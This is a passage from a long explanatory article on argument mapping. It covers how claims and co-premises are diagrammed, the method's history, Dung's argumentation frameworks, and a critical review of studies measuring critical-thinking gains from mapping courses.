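# Argument mapping: diagramming claims and objections to test reasoning

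## How an argument map is drawn and what it leaves out

An argument map is a diagram that puts each claim in an argument in its own box and uses lines to show which claims support or oppose others. Teachers use these maps to train critical thinking, the skill of identifying, analysing and judging arguments, and some intelligence analysts have learned the technique too. It has nineteenth-century precursors, but its present popularity owes a lot to the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who built a course at the University of Melbourne around it and developed the programs Reason!Able and Rationale for drawing maps on a screen.

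People often confuse argument maps with mind maps and concept maps. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, distinguishes them by the kind of relationship each shows. A line in a mind map joins ideas that someone associates. In a concept map, a line shows a relation between two things, such as one leading to the other. In an argument map, a line means that someone offers the lower claim as a reason to believe or disbelieve the claim above it.

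### Contentions, reasons and co-premises

The main claim, called the contention, goes at the top, and everything else on the map supports or opposes it, directly or indirectly. A reason is one or more claims that together support the claim above them, and an objection is one or more claims that together count against it. A rebuttal is an objection to an objection. The Rationale software colours reasons green, objections red and rebuttals orange. Any claim can have its own reasons and objections, so maps grow downwards until the mapper reaches something readers will accept without more argument, such as an expert's opinion or a published statistic.

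Each box holds one claim, written as a full sentence that a person could agree or disagree with. ReasoningLab's *Argument Mapping*, a short guide for users of Rationale, rules out questions and sentence fragments. The boxes omit words like "because" and "therefore", since the lines between boxes replace them.

The standard first exercise is "Socrates is mortal, because Socrates is human." The contention, "Socrates is mortal", goes on top, and "Socrates is human" goes below it. The argument also needs "All humans are mortal", so the mapper adds it in square brackets, which usually mark an unstated claim. The two lower claims are co-premises, meaning claims within a single reason that need each other to support the claim above, so they go side by side under one line.

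Beginners tend to draw a separate line to the contention from each of two claims that support it only together. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy, who took over van Gelder's course for a semester, reports that this was the most common mistake among his students. Two lines mean two separate reasons, so drawing them implies that if one reason fails, the other still supports the contention. Suppose a map shows "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" as separate reasons to think that Socrates is mortal. If someone discovers that not all humans are mortal, "Socrates is human" no longer gives any grounds for thinking that he will die. The argument has then lost all its support, but a reader of the map would think it had lost only half.

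Some claims support a conclusion independently. Davies and colleagues give the example of a couple who should go to Rome on holiday because it is beautiful, and also because they could visit relatives there, which they really need to do. Rome's beauty is a reason to go whether or not they can visit the relatives, so it gets its own line. The need to visit the relatives supports going only if the trip would make the visit possible, so those two claims share a line. A mapper can test whether two claims are independent by deleting one and checking whether the other still supports the conclusion.

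### Building a map: safe injecting rooms

Twardy imagines a newspaper editorial with the contention "Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts." Its stated reason is "Setting up safe injecting rooms will cut deaths among heroin addicts in Australia" (both quotations are slightly shortened). Most readers would go straight from the reason to the contention without noticing a gap.

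To find the gap, Twardy's students used two rules that Neil Thomason, another teacher of the method, had devised. The Rabbit Rule is that every meaningful term in a claim must appear at least once in each reason given for it. Thomason's version for students is "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits." The stated reason mentions Australia, the injecting rooms and the addicts, but it doesn't contain the "should" in the contention. The reason is a prediction and the contention is a recommendation, so there must be a hidden premise with a "should" in it. A fair guess is "Australia should do whatever cuts deaths among heroin addicts, provided it has no other serious social cost." Without the proviso, the editorial's author would be committed to saving these lives whatever the other harm to society, and Twardy warns that mappers usually go wrong by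 making hidden premises too strong.

The Holding Hands rule applies across premises. Every meaningful term in one premise must appear again, either in another premise of the same reason or in the claim above. "Cuts deaths" has a match in the stated reason, but "other serious social cost" does not, so the argument needs a third co-premise, "Setting up safe injecting rooms will have no other serious social cost."

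The same procedure works one level down, on the claim that the rooms will cut deaths in Australia. The reason given is that they have done so in other countries. That reason doesn't mention Australia, so the Rabbit Rule requires another hidden premise, that Australia is like those countries in the ways that matter. Twardy also supports the "should" premise with two more unstated claims. The first is that Australia should cut its overall death rate on the same terms. The second, which a sceptic could well question, is that fewer deaths among addicts would significantly lower that overall rate.

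That leaves the premise about social costs unsupported, which is the weakness Twardy identifies. A reason fails if any of its co-premises fails, so without grounds for thinking the rooms have no other serious cost, the whole reason fails. The map has no second reason for the contention, so it gives nobody a good reason to accept it. The rooms might still be excellent policy, but the editorial's argument for them depends on a premise it doesn't state.

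Twardy's map contains no objections, but the unsupported premise is an obvious place for one. An invented objection might be that the rooms will bring drug dealing to nearby streets, and an invented rebuttal that police patrols will keep the dealers away. With those added, and the support for the "should" premise omitted to save space, the map looks like this:

- Contention: Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts.
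  - Reason, with three co-premises:
    - Setting up safe injecting rooms will cut deaths among heroin addicts in Australia.
      - Reason: Such rooms have cut deaths among heroin addicts in other countries. [Australia is like those countries in the ways that matter.]
    - [Australia should do whatever cuts deaths among heroin addicts, provided it has no other serious social cost.]
    - [Setting up safe injecting rooms will have no other serious social cost.]
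      - Objection: Setting up safe injecting rooms will bring drug dealing to nearby streets. [Drug dealing in nearby streets is a serious social cost.]
        - Rebuttal: Police patrols will keep dealers off nearby streets. [If patrols keep dealers off nearby streets, the rooms will not bring drug dealing there.]

Critics often grant the stated premise but deny that the conclusion follows, which leaves the objection without an obvious target. In *Some Benefits and Limitations of Modern Argument Map Representation*, Rathkopf (2024) gives the example of someone who defends mass monitoring of digital communication as the best way to prevent terrorism. A critic replies that preventing terrorism isn't the only thing that matters. Rathkopf advises writing out the hidden premise that this reply disputes, roughly that a country should adopt whichever security policy prevents the most terrorism,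 and attaching the objection there. He admits that a hidden premise can always be worded in more than one way, so two careful mappers may attach the same objection to different premises.

A map that breaks the two rules probably has a gap in it. You can check by circling matching words, which Twardy reckons any 12-year-old could do, although his university students kept forgetting to for half the semester. But a worthless argument can still satisfy the rules. His favourite example is that nothing is better than a thick juicy steak, and a crust of bread is better than nothing, so a crust of bread is better than a thick juicy steak. Every term has a match, but "nothing" means "there is no thing that" in the first premise and "no food at all" in the second, and matching words can't reveal a change of meaning. "Socrates is mortal, because Socrates is mortal" also satisfies the rules.

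### From Whately to Rationale

Richard Whately drew arguments as trees in his *Elements of Logic* (1826), but few people copied him. John Henry Wigmore, a law professor at Northwestern University, later devised a chart to help advocates analyse the proof of facts at trial. Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart*, argues that Wigmore, unusually, judged an argument's strength by how well it meets objections. Goodwin also points out that Wigmore proposed his charts 37 years before Monroe Beardsley's *Practical Logic* (1950), which usually gets the credit. Beardsley's diagrams consist of numbers and arrows, and the reader looks up each number in a list of statements. Stephen Thomas added linked premises, now called co-premises, in 1973. Michael Scriven's *Reasoning* (1976) gave students a step-by-step procedure that included hidden assumptions. It didn't catch on, which Twardy attributes to drawing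 on paper, because anyone who changed their mind about the structure had to redraw the whole map. The software Reason!Able, and later Rationale, redrew maps automatically and let users put full sentences in the boxes, so readers no longer needed a separate list. Large sheets of paper and sticky notes apparently work almost as well.

Stephen Toulmin's model, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), comes from a different tradition and sorts the parts of an argument by function. The data are the facts someone starts from, and the claim is what they conclude. A warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim, and a rebuttal names the conditions under which it would fail. In the Socrates argument, "Socrates is human" would be data and "All humans are mortal" the warrant, whereas a modern map treats them as co-premises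 of equal standing. Toulmin's rebuttal is an "unless" clause, unlike the rebuttal on a modern map, which answers an objection. Modern maps have no counterpart to his qualifier. Rathkopf thinks the simpler system can represent a wider range of arguments than Toulmin's, but that this generality has a drawback.

### Getting from prose to boxes

One drawback of argument mapping is that somebody has to decide what the claims are. Twardy gave his students a two-sentence letter to a newspaper, written in reply to an academic who argued that Shakespeare was Italian because almost half his plays are set in Italy. The letter-writer answered that nearly all of Isaac Asimov's novels are set in outer space, and asked whether that made him a Martian. The students disagreed wildly, even about what the letter's conclusion was. It could be that Shakespeare wasn't Italian, or it could be the more modest point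 that a play's setting doesn't show where its author was born, which the Asimov example supports much better.

Grammar doesn't determine how to divide a text into boxes. The text linguist Herman, in *Argument mapping*, considers the sentence "Multiple delays should cause the likely abandonment of the project." It is a single clause, but a mapper would want two boxes because it contains both a prediction and the grounds for it. With "caused" in place of "should cause", the sentence explains something that has already happened. Adding "I think" to the start of a similar sentence makes the causal link itself the claim to defend. Herman proposes dividing a text by the role each part plays in the argument. That seems right, though it means the mapper must understand the argument before dividing it.

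Explanations are particularly hard to map because they use the same words as arguments. Twardy's older students read about a researcher who visited some 250 hotels and restaurants in the American South in 1930 with two Chinese friends. All but one served them. Six months later he wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese customers, and nearly all of the 130 that replied said no. The textbook offered this as evidence for a theory that people act inconsistently with their stated beliefs. Most of the students drew the argument upside down, with the theory as a reason to believe the results. The theory would explain the results, but the reason to believe them is the experiment. After Twardy pointed this out, most students corrected themselves within a map or two. He doubts he would have spotted the confusion in an essay.

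Hypothetical reasoning is harder to fix. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, the speaker assumes something in order to show that it leads to a contradiction. In Rathkopf's example, if time travel were possible, his friend Destiny could go back to 1960 and kill her grandfather. But then she would never have existed and couldn't have killed anyone, so time travel is impossible. On a map, "Time travel is possible" has to appear as a premise under a contention that denies it. Rathkopf suggests drawing two maps, one that runs as far as the contradiction and another that reasons from it. Herman prefers the philosopher James Freeman's method of putting a frame around the whole supposition.

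In *Introduction. Making Reasoning Visible*, Herman makes a related complaint that maps don't show who asserts what. Take a writer who grants that some public television isn't worth the licence fee, but argues that everyone should pay anyway because the country needs independent media. Ordinary mapping software puts the point about bad programmes in a red box under the contention. Herman objects that this point supports a conclusion of its own, that people may fairly refuse to pay, which the map leaves out. The colour also doesn't show whether the writer accepts the point or is only reporting what opponents think. Herman would use columns instead, with conceded points on the left, the writer's own case in the middle and "unless" conditions on the right.

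Herman knows that this makes the diagram busier. He tries his method on the poster that recruited for Charles de Gaulle's Free France in 1940. The central passage becomes thirteen numbered statements, joined by connecting words that Herman had to supply, and even he doubts some of the links. He also gives a five-line version: France has not yet lost the war, because immense forces remain in reserve and will crush the enemy, but France must be among the victors to regain its greatness, so the French should join de Gaulle. This version is much easier to criticise, but it omits the rulers who panicked and forgot their honour, and someone who saw only those five lines would not know that the poster mentioned them. Herman warns of an "illusion of transparency" here, which is a good reason to keep the original text next to the map.

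A map of a big public question may never be finished. One critic argued that even a simple claim like "lockdowns hurt the economy" breaks up into questions about magnitude, alternatives and the value of civil rights, and that this defeats the purpose of mapping. The mapper justjamiejoyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, answers that these questions are the map. That's fair, but someone still has to choose which questions to follow, and readers can't see the ones left out.

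### Which claims survive

A finished map doesn't determine how strong the support is, so a person has to judge that. Counting boxes doesn't help, since one conclusive reason outweighs any number of poor ones. Reason!Able let users shade strong reasons bright green and weak ones pale, but the shade only recorded a judgment the user had already made. In Rathkopf's procedure, a person takes each reason in turn and asks whether its premises could all be true and the claim above it still false, and then whether the premises without further support are likely to be true.

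Computer scientists can calculate which arguments survive once all the attacks are known, using a framework from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The framework is a pair, (AR, *attacks*), where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* lists which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if every argument that attacks it is attacked by some member of S. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and every member is acceptable with respect to the set.

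Let A be the argument for injecting rooms, B the objection about drug dealing and C the rebuttal about patrols. C attacks B, and B attacks A. To find what even a sceptic should accept, start with the empty set and keep adding whatever is acceptable:

- With nothing accepted yet, only C qualifies, because nothing attacks it.
- With C accepted, A qualifies too, because C attacks A's only attacker.
- Another round adds nothing, so the process stops at {A, C}.

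Dung calls this result the grounded extension. It includes C and A but not B. A fourth argument, D, could be that patrols only move the dealers one street further on. D attacks C, so the same steps now give {D, B}, and the case for injecting rooms fails.

Sometimes the calculation favors neither side. In a well-known example, Nixon is a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, but he is also a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines "preferred" extensions, the largest admissible sets, and this example has two, one for each side.

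The method takes the arguments and a complete list of attacks as its input, and leaves out each argument's internal structure. It has no co-premises, no support from one argument to another and no degrees of strength. An unanswered attack always succeeds, however weak it is. Before anyone can run the calculation on the injecting-rooms debate, they have to decide whether the point about police patrols defeats the point about drug dealing, and neither the map nor Dung's definitions provide a way to decide this.

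## Test scores before and after argument-mapping courses

A map doesn't evaluate an argument, so teachers who use maps hope that students who draw enough of them become better judges of arguments. The easiest way to check is to test a class at the start and end of a course. Van Gelder's group at Melbourne started doing this in 1999, and others have since done the same. Without a comparison group, such studies are much better at showing that students improved than at showing why.

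### Effect sizes and the CCTST

Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, report on 232 students who took the Melbourne mapping course in 2002 or 2003. The students' average score on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST) rose from 18.82 out of 34 before the course to 22.40 after it, a gain of 3.58 points, or 19%.

Neither figure means much to someone who uses a different test, because a four-point gain is large when most people score within four points of the average but trivial when scores range over hundreds of points. Researchers therefore divide the gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The result is called the effect size, often written *d*. The CCTST manual gives a standard deviation of 4.46 for American college students, so a gain of 3.58 points is an effect size of 0.80.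 A student who starts in the middle of the group and gains 0.8 standard deviations ends up above about 79% of the group's original scores.

In *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002*, Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues (2002) calculate the gain in standard deviations in two ways. Their 2001 class gained 3.98 points, which is 0.82 standard deviations if you use the standard deviation of the class's own pre-test scores and 0.89 if you use the one in the test manual.

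The CCTST has 34 multiple-choice questions and takes about 40 minutes. In Twardy's version of a typical question, students read that Susan and Andrew both eat out when Mark is late for dinner, then choose which of several statements must be true. The test has two forms. About half the Melbourne students took form A at the start and form B at the end, and the rest did the reverse, so any difference in difficulty should roughly cancel out. The higher of each student's two scores counted for 5% of their grade, to make students try on both tests. This doesn't quite equalise motivation, since anyone who knew the rule could treat the first test as a trial run. In 2003 the second test was also part of the final exam.

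### Melbourne and Monash

The Melbourne course was based on "deliberate practice", an idea from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who found that top performers in many fields had spent thousands of hours on exercises aimed at particular skills, with a coach to correct them. A university can't afford a coach for each student, so van Gelder's group used software and model answers as a partial substitute. For 12 weeks, students had two lectures and a tutorial each week and worked through four modules of mapping exercises, from simple to complex. Each module ended with about six homework problems and a class exam. Tutors had time to mark only two of the problems, and Twardy thought that faster and more frequent marking would raise the gain above 1.0.

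Twardy's colleagues at Monash, a nearby university, accepted a challenge to compare their students' CCTST gains with Melbourne's. The Monash students started slightly ahead and finished well behind. Twardy, sceptical of the result, suspected a founder effect, in which students respond to the enthusiasm of a teacher who invented the method. So in 2002 he took over the Melbourne lectures, with little teaching experience, and by his own account taught the first half poorly. Of about 135 students in the class, 117 took both tests, and they gained 0.72.

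That is good evidence that the gains didn't depend on van Gelder giving the lectures. But he taught two of the nine tutorials, and he had developed the software and the course materials. Twardy's class also makes up half of the 232 students behind the 0.80 figure, so the two results aren't independent. The other half, the 2003 class, must have gained about 0.88.

An earlier comparison kept the teacher the same. In the first semester of 1999, van Gelder taught the subject by traditional methods, and his students gained almost nothing on another test, the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal. The next semester he used a prototype of the mapping method, and that class gained 0.39. But most of the difference in gains came from the mapping class starting about two and a half points lower. According to the raw scores in Donohue and colleagues' report, the two classes finished less than a point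 apart, at 64.0 and 64.9 out of 80.

The Monash philosophers then tried several teaching methods in their own course. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes software in which students highlight the conclusion and premises of a short text. A green tick or red cross immediately shows whether they have put each piece in the right place. The 43 students who used it and took both tests gained 0.45.

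In later semesters, the gain in the same course was 0.19 in its standard form, 0.22 with Reason!Able (the Melbourne software) but no automated feedback, and 0.40 with peer instruction, in which students vote on a question in a lecture, argue about it with a neighbour and vote again. The peer-instruction version included no special mapping exercises. The table gives CCTST gains in standard deviations, all calculated with the manual's standard deviation or one almost identical to it, which is why Twardy's class appears as 0.73.

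| Course | Mapping software? | Students | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne critical thinking, 2000 | Yes | 50 | 0.89 |
| Melbourne critical thinking, 2001 | Yes | 114 | 0.89 |
| Melbourne critical thinking, 2002 (Twardy) | Yes | 117 | 0.73 |
| Monash philosophy, 2001 | No | 61 | 0.29 |
| Monash, half philosophy and half critical thinking, 2001 | No | 174 | 0.29 |
| Melbourne history and philosophy of science, 2001 | No | 42 | 0.34 |
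| Monash critical thinking, automated feedback, 2004 | Yes | 43 | 0.45 |
| Monash critical thinking, standard, 2004 | No | 65 | 0.19 |
| Monash critical thinking, Reason!Able, 2005 | Yes | 41 | 0.22 |
| Monash critical thinking, peer instruction, 2006 | No | 40 | 0.40 |

The Monash classes were small, and Butchart and colleagues warn that the differences between them don't support reliable conclusions. Still, the 0.22 gain is evidence against the idea that the software itself produces the improvement, since Melbourne students using the same program gained over three times as much.

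Teaching to the test probably doesn't explain the Melbourne gains. Mapping exercises look nothing like CCTST questions, and students don't have time to draw maps during the test. The CCTST has weaknesses, and mapping courses have produced smaller gains on LSAT Logical Reasoning questions. But the Melbourne students also improved on a written test in which they had to identify and evaluate the reasoning in a short text. Two outside experts marked the answers without knowing which came from the start of the course. Both found that students had improved, but they differed on how much. For the same 62 students in 2000, one marker's scores gave a gain of 0.54 and the other's gave 1.13. Van Gelder, in *How to Improve Critical Thinking Using Educational Technology* (2001), acknowledged that the two markers' scores were only weakly correlated.

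A little evidence also suggests that the gains last. Twenty students from the 2001 class retook the CCTST more than nine months after the course, and their average was 23.70, the same as at the end of the course. But these students chose to come back, and they had scored above the class average from the start.

### How much would students have gained anyway?

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pools 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. The average gain, weighted by study size, was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 for the 15 courses he classed as high-intensity. He describes the analysis as work in progress, and many of the studies are unpublished.

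Van Gelder compares these figures with two benchmarks. Students gain about 0.11 in an ordinary semester at college, which leaves roughly 0.6 for the mapping course. A 2008 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, covering 117 studies of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching, found an average effect of 0.34. He concludes that mapping courses appear substantially more effective than critical-thinking teaching in general.

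The 0.11 figure is probably too low for the Melbourne students. It comes from a master's thesis that pools many tests and students at every stage of a degree. The Melbourne course was a first-year subject, and students may improve fastest in their first year. In 2004, van Gelder and his co-authors put the background gain at 0.3 and credited their method with the remaining 0.5. The three comparison classes in 2001 also gained about 0.3. Those students also took the CCTST twice, so their gains include any benefit from familiarity with the test. But two of the classes included some critical-thinking teaching, so subtracting 0.3 may slightly understate the method's effect.

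Motivation, however, could make mapping look better than it should. Donohue and colleagues describe the 5% grade incentive only for the mapping classes. If the comparison students had no such reason to try hard on the second test, their gains understate what they had learned. Drop-outs could also have inflated the average gain from mapping. About a fifth of the 292 students enrolled at Melbourne in 2002 and 2003 didn't complete both tests, and those who stayed may have been the ones who were learning most.

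The 0.34 is a different sort of number from the 0.7. Abrami's team pooled many studies in which one group learned critical thinking and another didn't, so the effect is often the difference between two groups, with the background gain already removed. The 0.7 still includes it. To see how much this matters, it helps to look at a larger meta-analysis that Abrami and colleagues published in 2015. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a short review from the Technical University of Munich, breaks down its results by design:

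- 0.39 for studies that tested a single group before and after (363 studies)
- 0.33 for quasi-experiments (361 studies)
- 0.30 for true experiments, with random assignment (128 studies)

Studies without a comparison group gave results about 0.1 higher than true experiments. Taking 0.1 off the mapping average leaves 0.6, still nearly double the 0.34. But the 0.1 is a gap between averages over different courses, and it may be a poor guide to any particular course. If the right deduction is the 0.3 from the Melbourne comparison classes, the mapping average falls to 0.4, and most of its advantage over other critical-thinking courses disappears. The effects in the 2008 meta-analysis also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so many courses without maps must have done much better than 0.34. Van Gelder accepts that some other method might work just as well.

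*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007), the thesis behind van Gelder's first benchmark, makes a fairer comparison by using uncontrolled before-and-after gains for courses with and without mapping. Álvarez Ortiz estimated that students taking neither philosophy nor critical thinking gained 0.12 standard deviations over a semester (van Gelder's chapter has 0.11). Students in philosophy departments' critical-thinking courses gained 0.34 without mapping and 0.68 with it. All these gains include some effect of test practice and growing older. The comparison suggests that students gain about a third of a standard deviation more in mapping courses than in traditional ones, which is a decent result for one semester. But the courses had different teachers and were at different universities, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the maps from that of everything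 else in the courses.

Nearly all of this work has some connection to van Gelder. He supervised the thesis, and his team had gathered much of its data before Álvarez Ortiz arrived. His company, Austhink, helped fund the Melbourne studies and later sold Rationale. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and Donohue and colleagues offered their raw data to anyone who asked. Including unpublished studies is good practice, because researchers often don't publish disappointing results, but outsiders can't read those studies to check them. Van Gelder's list of published studies includes both Twardy's paper and the 2004 one, but he doesn't mention that they share a class or say whether he counted it once.

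### Is weak practice to blame for weak results?

Van Gelder gave a general reply to results like Monash's in a 2006 blog post. He complained that people trying to replicate the Melbourne gains kept the maps but dropped most of the practice. His method called for lots of practice with mapping software, and he predicted that courses with less practice would see smaller gains. When a mapping study disappoints, he wants readers to ask whether the students practiced enough.

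The Melbourne software logged how long students used it, and heavier users gained more on average. Among 47 students from 2002 with reliable records, the lighter users averaged 5.3 hours and gained 2.38 points (about 0.53 standard deviations), while the heavier users averaged 13.5 hours and gained 5.17 points (about 1.16). Butchart and colleagues estimate that their students spent five to seven hours on the automated exercises, so their gain of 0.45 standard deviations is roughly what one would expect from the Melbourne figures.

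The pattern is less tidy when Donohue and colleagues split the same students into four groups:

| Average hours of use | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3.17 |
| 7.1 | 1.58 |
| 11.4 | 4.23 |
| 17.4 | 6.40 |

Each group had only 10 to 13 students, so the dip could easily be due to chance. A bigger problem is that students chose their own hours, and whatever made some practise more may also have made them improve more. Motivation is the obvious candidate, although students' self-reported motivation had almost no correlation with their gains. In the larger sample from 2002 and 2003, the correlation between hours and gain was 0.31, so practice time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in gains.

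In the pooled studies, high-intensity courses also seem to have produced larger gains. If the 26 studies were of similar size, the 11 outside the high-intensity group averaged about 0.5, compared with 0.85 for the rest. But van Gelder's own team sorted the studies, counting a course as high-intensity if mapping was the central activity, students did lots of homework and the instructors were highly proficient at mapping. That definition mixes practice with good teaching and sets no number of hours. Van Gelder also doesn't say whether the people rating the courses already knew the results. If they did, they may have been quicker to notice too little homework in courses with small gains. Álvarez Ortiz found a smaller difference, with 0.78 for courses with lots of mapping practice and 0.68 for mapping courses overall. However, seven of the ten results behind the 0.68 came from the high-practice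 courses, so only three came from courses with less practice.

Researchers could test the reply that students needed more practice if it were made as a prediction. After the results are in, it probably can't be shown wrong, because a critic can always say that students needed more. The average Melbourne student logged about ten hours, which isn't a lot for a semester. If students in a course with trained instructors logged at least that much and still gained no more than students in an ordinary critical-thinking class, that would be evidence against the reply. A better test would be to assign students at random to different amounts of practice. Van Gelder and colleagues called for a similar experiment in 2004 but said they didn't have the resources to run it.

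In 2015, van Gelder still thought that gains of one to two standard deviations might be possible if teachers combined mapping with other proven techniques, such as peer instruction. The Melbourne Critical Thinking Project had already tried such a combination in 2011 and 2012. *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (van der Brugge, 2018) reports that the project's results were mixed and hard to interpret because of problems with its methods. Van der Brugge still thinks the case for mapping is clearer than the case for any other method of teaching critical thinking, but she suspects that mapping works mainly by helping teachers teach.

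## Comparisons with control groups, and whether the diagram itself helps

Mapping courses might work because diagrams make arguments easier to follow. They might also work because students spend a semester practising on arguments while someone corrects their mistakes, in which case a course without maps could do just as well. Van Gelder's explanation drew on both ideas. In 2007, while writing the paper *The Rationale for Rationale™*, he posted draft sections on his blog proposing three overlapping reasons why mapping software might help people reason.

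One explanation is that the software makes arguments easier to handle. In his draft on usability, van Gelder points out that a prose writer has only words like "hence", sentence order, paragraph breaks and context to show how claims fit together. Mapping software adds colour, shape, lines and position. He compares it to an advanced windsurfing board, which is hard for beginners but much better for people who have learned to ride it. He argues that students benefit because they can do more and better practice than with traditional methods, so his explanation also depends partly on practice.

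Diagrams may also help by relieving short-term memory. In his draft on complementation, van Gelder writes that most people find it hard to play tic-tac-toe in their heads, and a serious argument has far more parts. A map keeps the parts on the screen and uses colour to show how they relate. For example, someone might write that dogs, wolves and chimps are social animals too, and that humans didn't invent empathy and morality. A reader of the prose must work out which claim supports the other. On a map, the lower box is green, so a trained reader knows it is a reason before reading either claim.

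In his draft on semiformality, van Gelder also conjectures that people reason best somewhere between everyday argument, which he considers too sloppy, and formal logic, which he considers too rigid. The rules of mapping add some formality but still leave a lot to judgment. He admits that Rationale may be too formal or not formal enough.

Much of what a mapping course involves doesn't require a diagram. People can write full sentences and state their assumptions in an indented outline, and a good teacher can set plenty of practice without maps. To isolate the diagram's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same teaching and practice, with maps for one group and prose or outlines for the other. Comparing a mapping course with no course tests only the combined effect of the teaching, practice and maps.

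### The Princeton seminar

Mapping combined with extensive practice and feedback did well at Princeton. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, compared 105 first-year students who took a 12-week mapping seminar between 2013 and 2017 with 56 who didn't. Each class had 15 students. For three hours a week they worked in twos and threes, mapping passages by philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis. Three instructors walked around helping but rarely explained the readings. Students spent another five and a half hours a week on mapping homework, which they revised after comments and then submitted for detailed written feedback. The course aimed for at least ten hours of practice a week, about as much as the average Melbourne student in 2002 spent using the software in a whole semester.

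Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, so they mainly recruited controls who had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't because it was full. That makes it less likely that the seminar students were simply keener on arguments than the controls. But the controls received $20 or nothing, and they may not have tried as hard on the second test as students who had just spent a semester on the subject.

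Both groups answered LSAT Logical Reasoning questions at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. Seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and controls by 0.48. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

That figure isn't comparable to the pooled gain of 0.7 from van Gelder's before-and-after studies. The 0.71 already has the controls' gain subtracted, which makes it more impressive. But it was calculated by dividing by the spread of students' gains rather than the spread of their scores. Gains usually vary less, because strong students score well both times and weak students badly both times, so dividing by their spread gives a larger figure. The table shows how much this choice changes the result.

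| Difference between the groups | Divided by | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 questions (2.6 minus 0.48) | 2.94, the standard deviation of gains | 0.72 |
| 2.12 questions | 4.1, the standard deviation of pretest scores | 0.52 |
| 1.5 questions, adjusted for pretest scores | 4.1, the standard deviation of pretest scores | 0.37 |

The top row matches the published 0.71, allowing for rounding. Cullen and colleagues don't report the other two effect sizes, which come from simple arithmetic on numbers they do report.

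The bottom row is adjusted because seminar students started about 1.5 questions behind, at 15.9 against 17.4. Across the study, each extra question a student got right on the pretest went with a gain about 0.4 questions smaller, partly because some low scorers had just had a bad day. A 1.5-question deficit would therefore add about 0.6 questions to the gain without any help from the seminar, and subtracting that from 2.12 leaves 1.5. If the seminar students really were weaker at the start, and not just unlucky, this adjustment is too large. The true figure is probably around 0.4 or 0.5, which is still a good result for one semester on a test very different from the coursework.

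The seminar students' essays also scored higher on structure, accuracy and understanding. For one unit, the 15 students in one seminar class read the same texts and wrote on the same topics as students in a large introductory philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay, or what the study was about, scored those 15 essays and 44 chosen at random from the lecture course. The combined effect size was 0.87, but with so few essays, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48. Cullen and colleagues don't report essay scores from the start of the semester, so some of the gap may have been there already.

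The controls had no intensive training in analysing arguments by any method, so the design can't show how much of the improvement came from the diagrams, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. In 2018 they were running experiments that could show this. They planned to teach beginners to analyse arguments using either diagrams or prose, then have them answer questions about short texts with either a map or a matched verbal description in front of them. The results don't appear to have been published.

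### The trouble with the CCTST

Princeton's use of the LSAT matters because most of the earlier evidence comes from the CCTST. Students in the Melbourne Critical Thinking Project of 2011 and 2012 took both tests, and according to Cullen and colleagues, the effect on LSAT questions was only a third as large as on the CCTST. If the pooled effect of 0.7 shrank by the same proportion, it would be less than 0.25.

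Nobody knows exactly why the two tests disagree, but Cullen and colleagues suspect that the CCTST is a poor test. They cite studies that found low internal consistency, meaning that doing well on some of its questions doesn't predict doing well on the rest. Critics also doubt that the test measures critical thinking, and they report that its two forms aren't equivalent and share some identical or nearly identical questions. The Melbourne team swapped the order of the forms for half the class, but this doesn't help with repeated questions, which students may remember or have discussed since the first test. The comparison classes would have seen the same repeats, however, so these can't easily explain why the mapping classes gained more.

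The complaint about internal consistency is less clear-cut. Dwyer's (2011) doctoral thesis at Galway, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, cites figures from the CCTST's developers that range from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The LSAT forms used at Princeton scored 0.79 and 0.81. Either the critics gave the CCTST to very different students or some of the reported figures are wrong.

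Van der Brugge, who worked on the Princeton study and reviewed the Melbourne project, raises the broader objection that even when critical-thinking tests are reliable, it isn't yet clear that they measure more than intelligence or critical reading. She would drop "critical thinking" as a goal and teach students to read well and understand the basic structure of arguments.

Her view that maps help mainly as a medium for teaching fits what happened at Princeton. Students there often drew co-premises as independent reasons, as Twardy's students had. An instructor can see that mistake on a map at a glance and correct it the same week, whereas an essay with the same confusion might only seem vague. If that is how maps help, the diagram and the feedback aren't competing explanations, because the diagram makes good feedback easier to give. It would also explain why students who get maps without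 much feedback, like those who used Reason!Able at Monash, tend to gain less. But an outline might expose the same mistakes, and van der Brugge's explanation doesn't rule that out.

### Maps against prose and outlines

A few experiments do give people the same argument in different formats. After the seminar study, Cullen and Vidushi Sharma ran an online pilot on political bias, reported in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*. They randomly assigned American readers to see an argument for a wall on the Mexican border as either prose or a map. Among prose readers, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did. That gap disappeared among map readers, and opponents rated the map 0.63 standard deviations higher than other opponents rated the prose.

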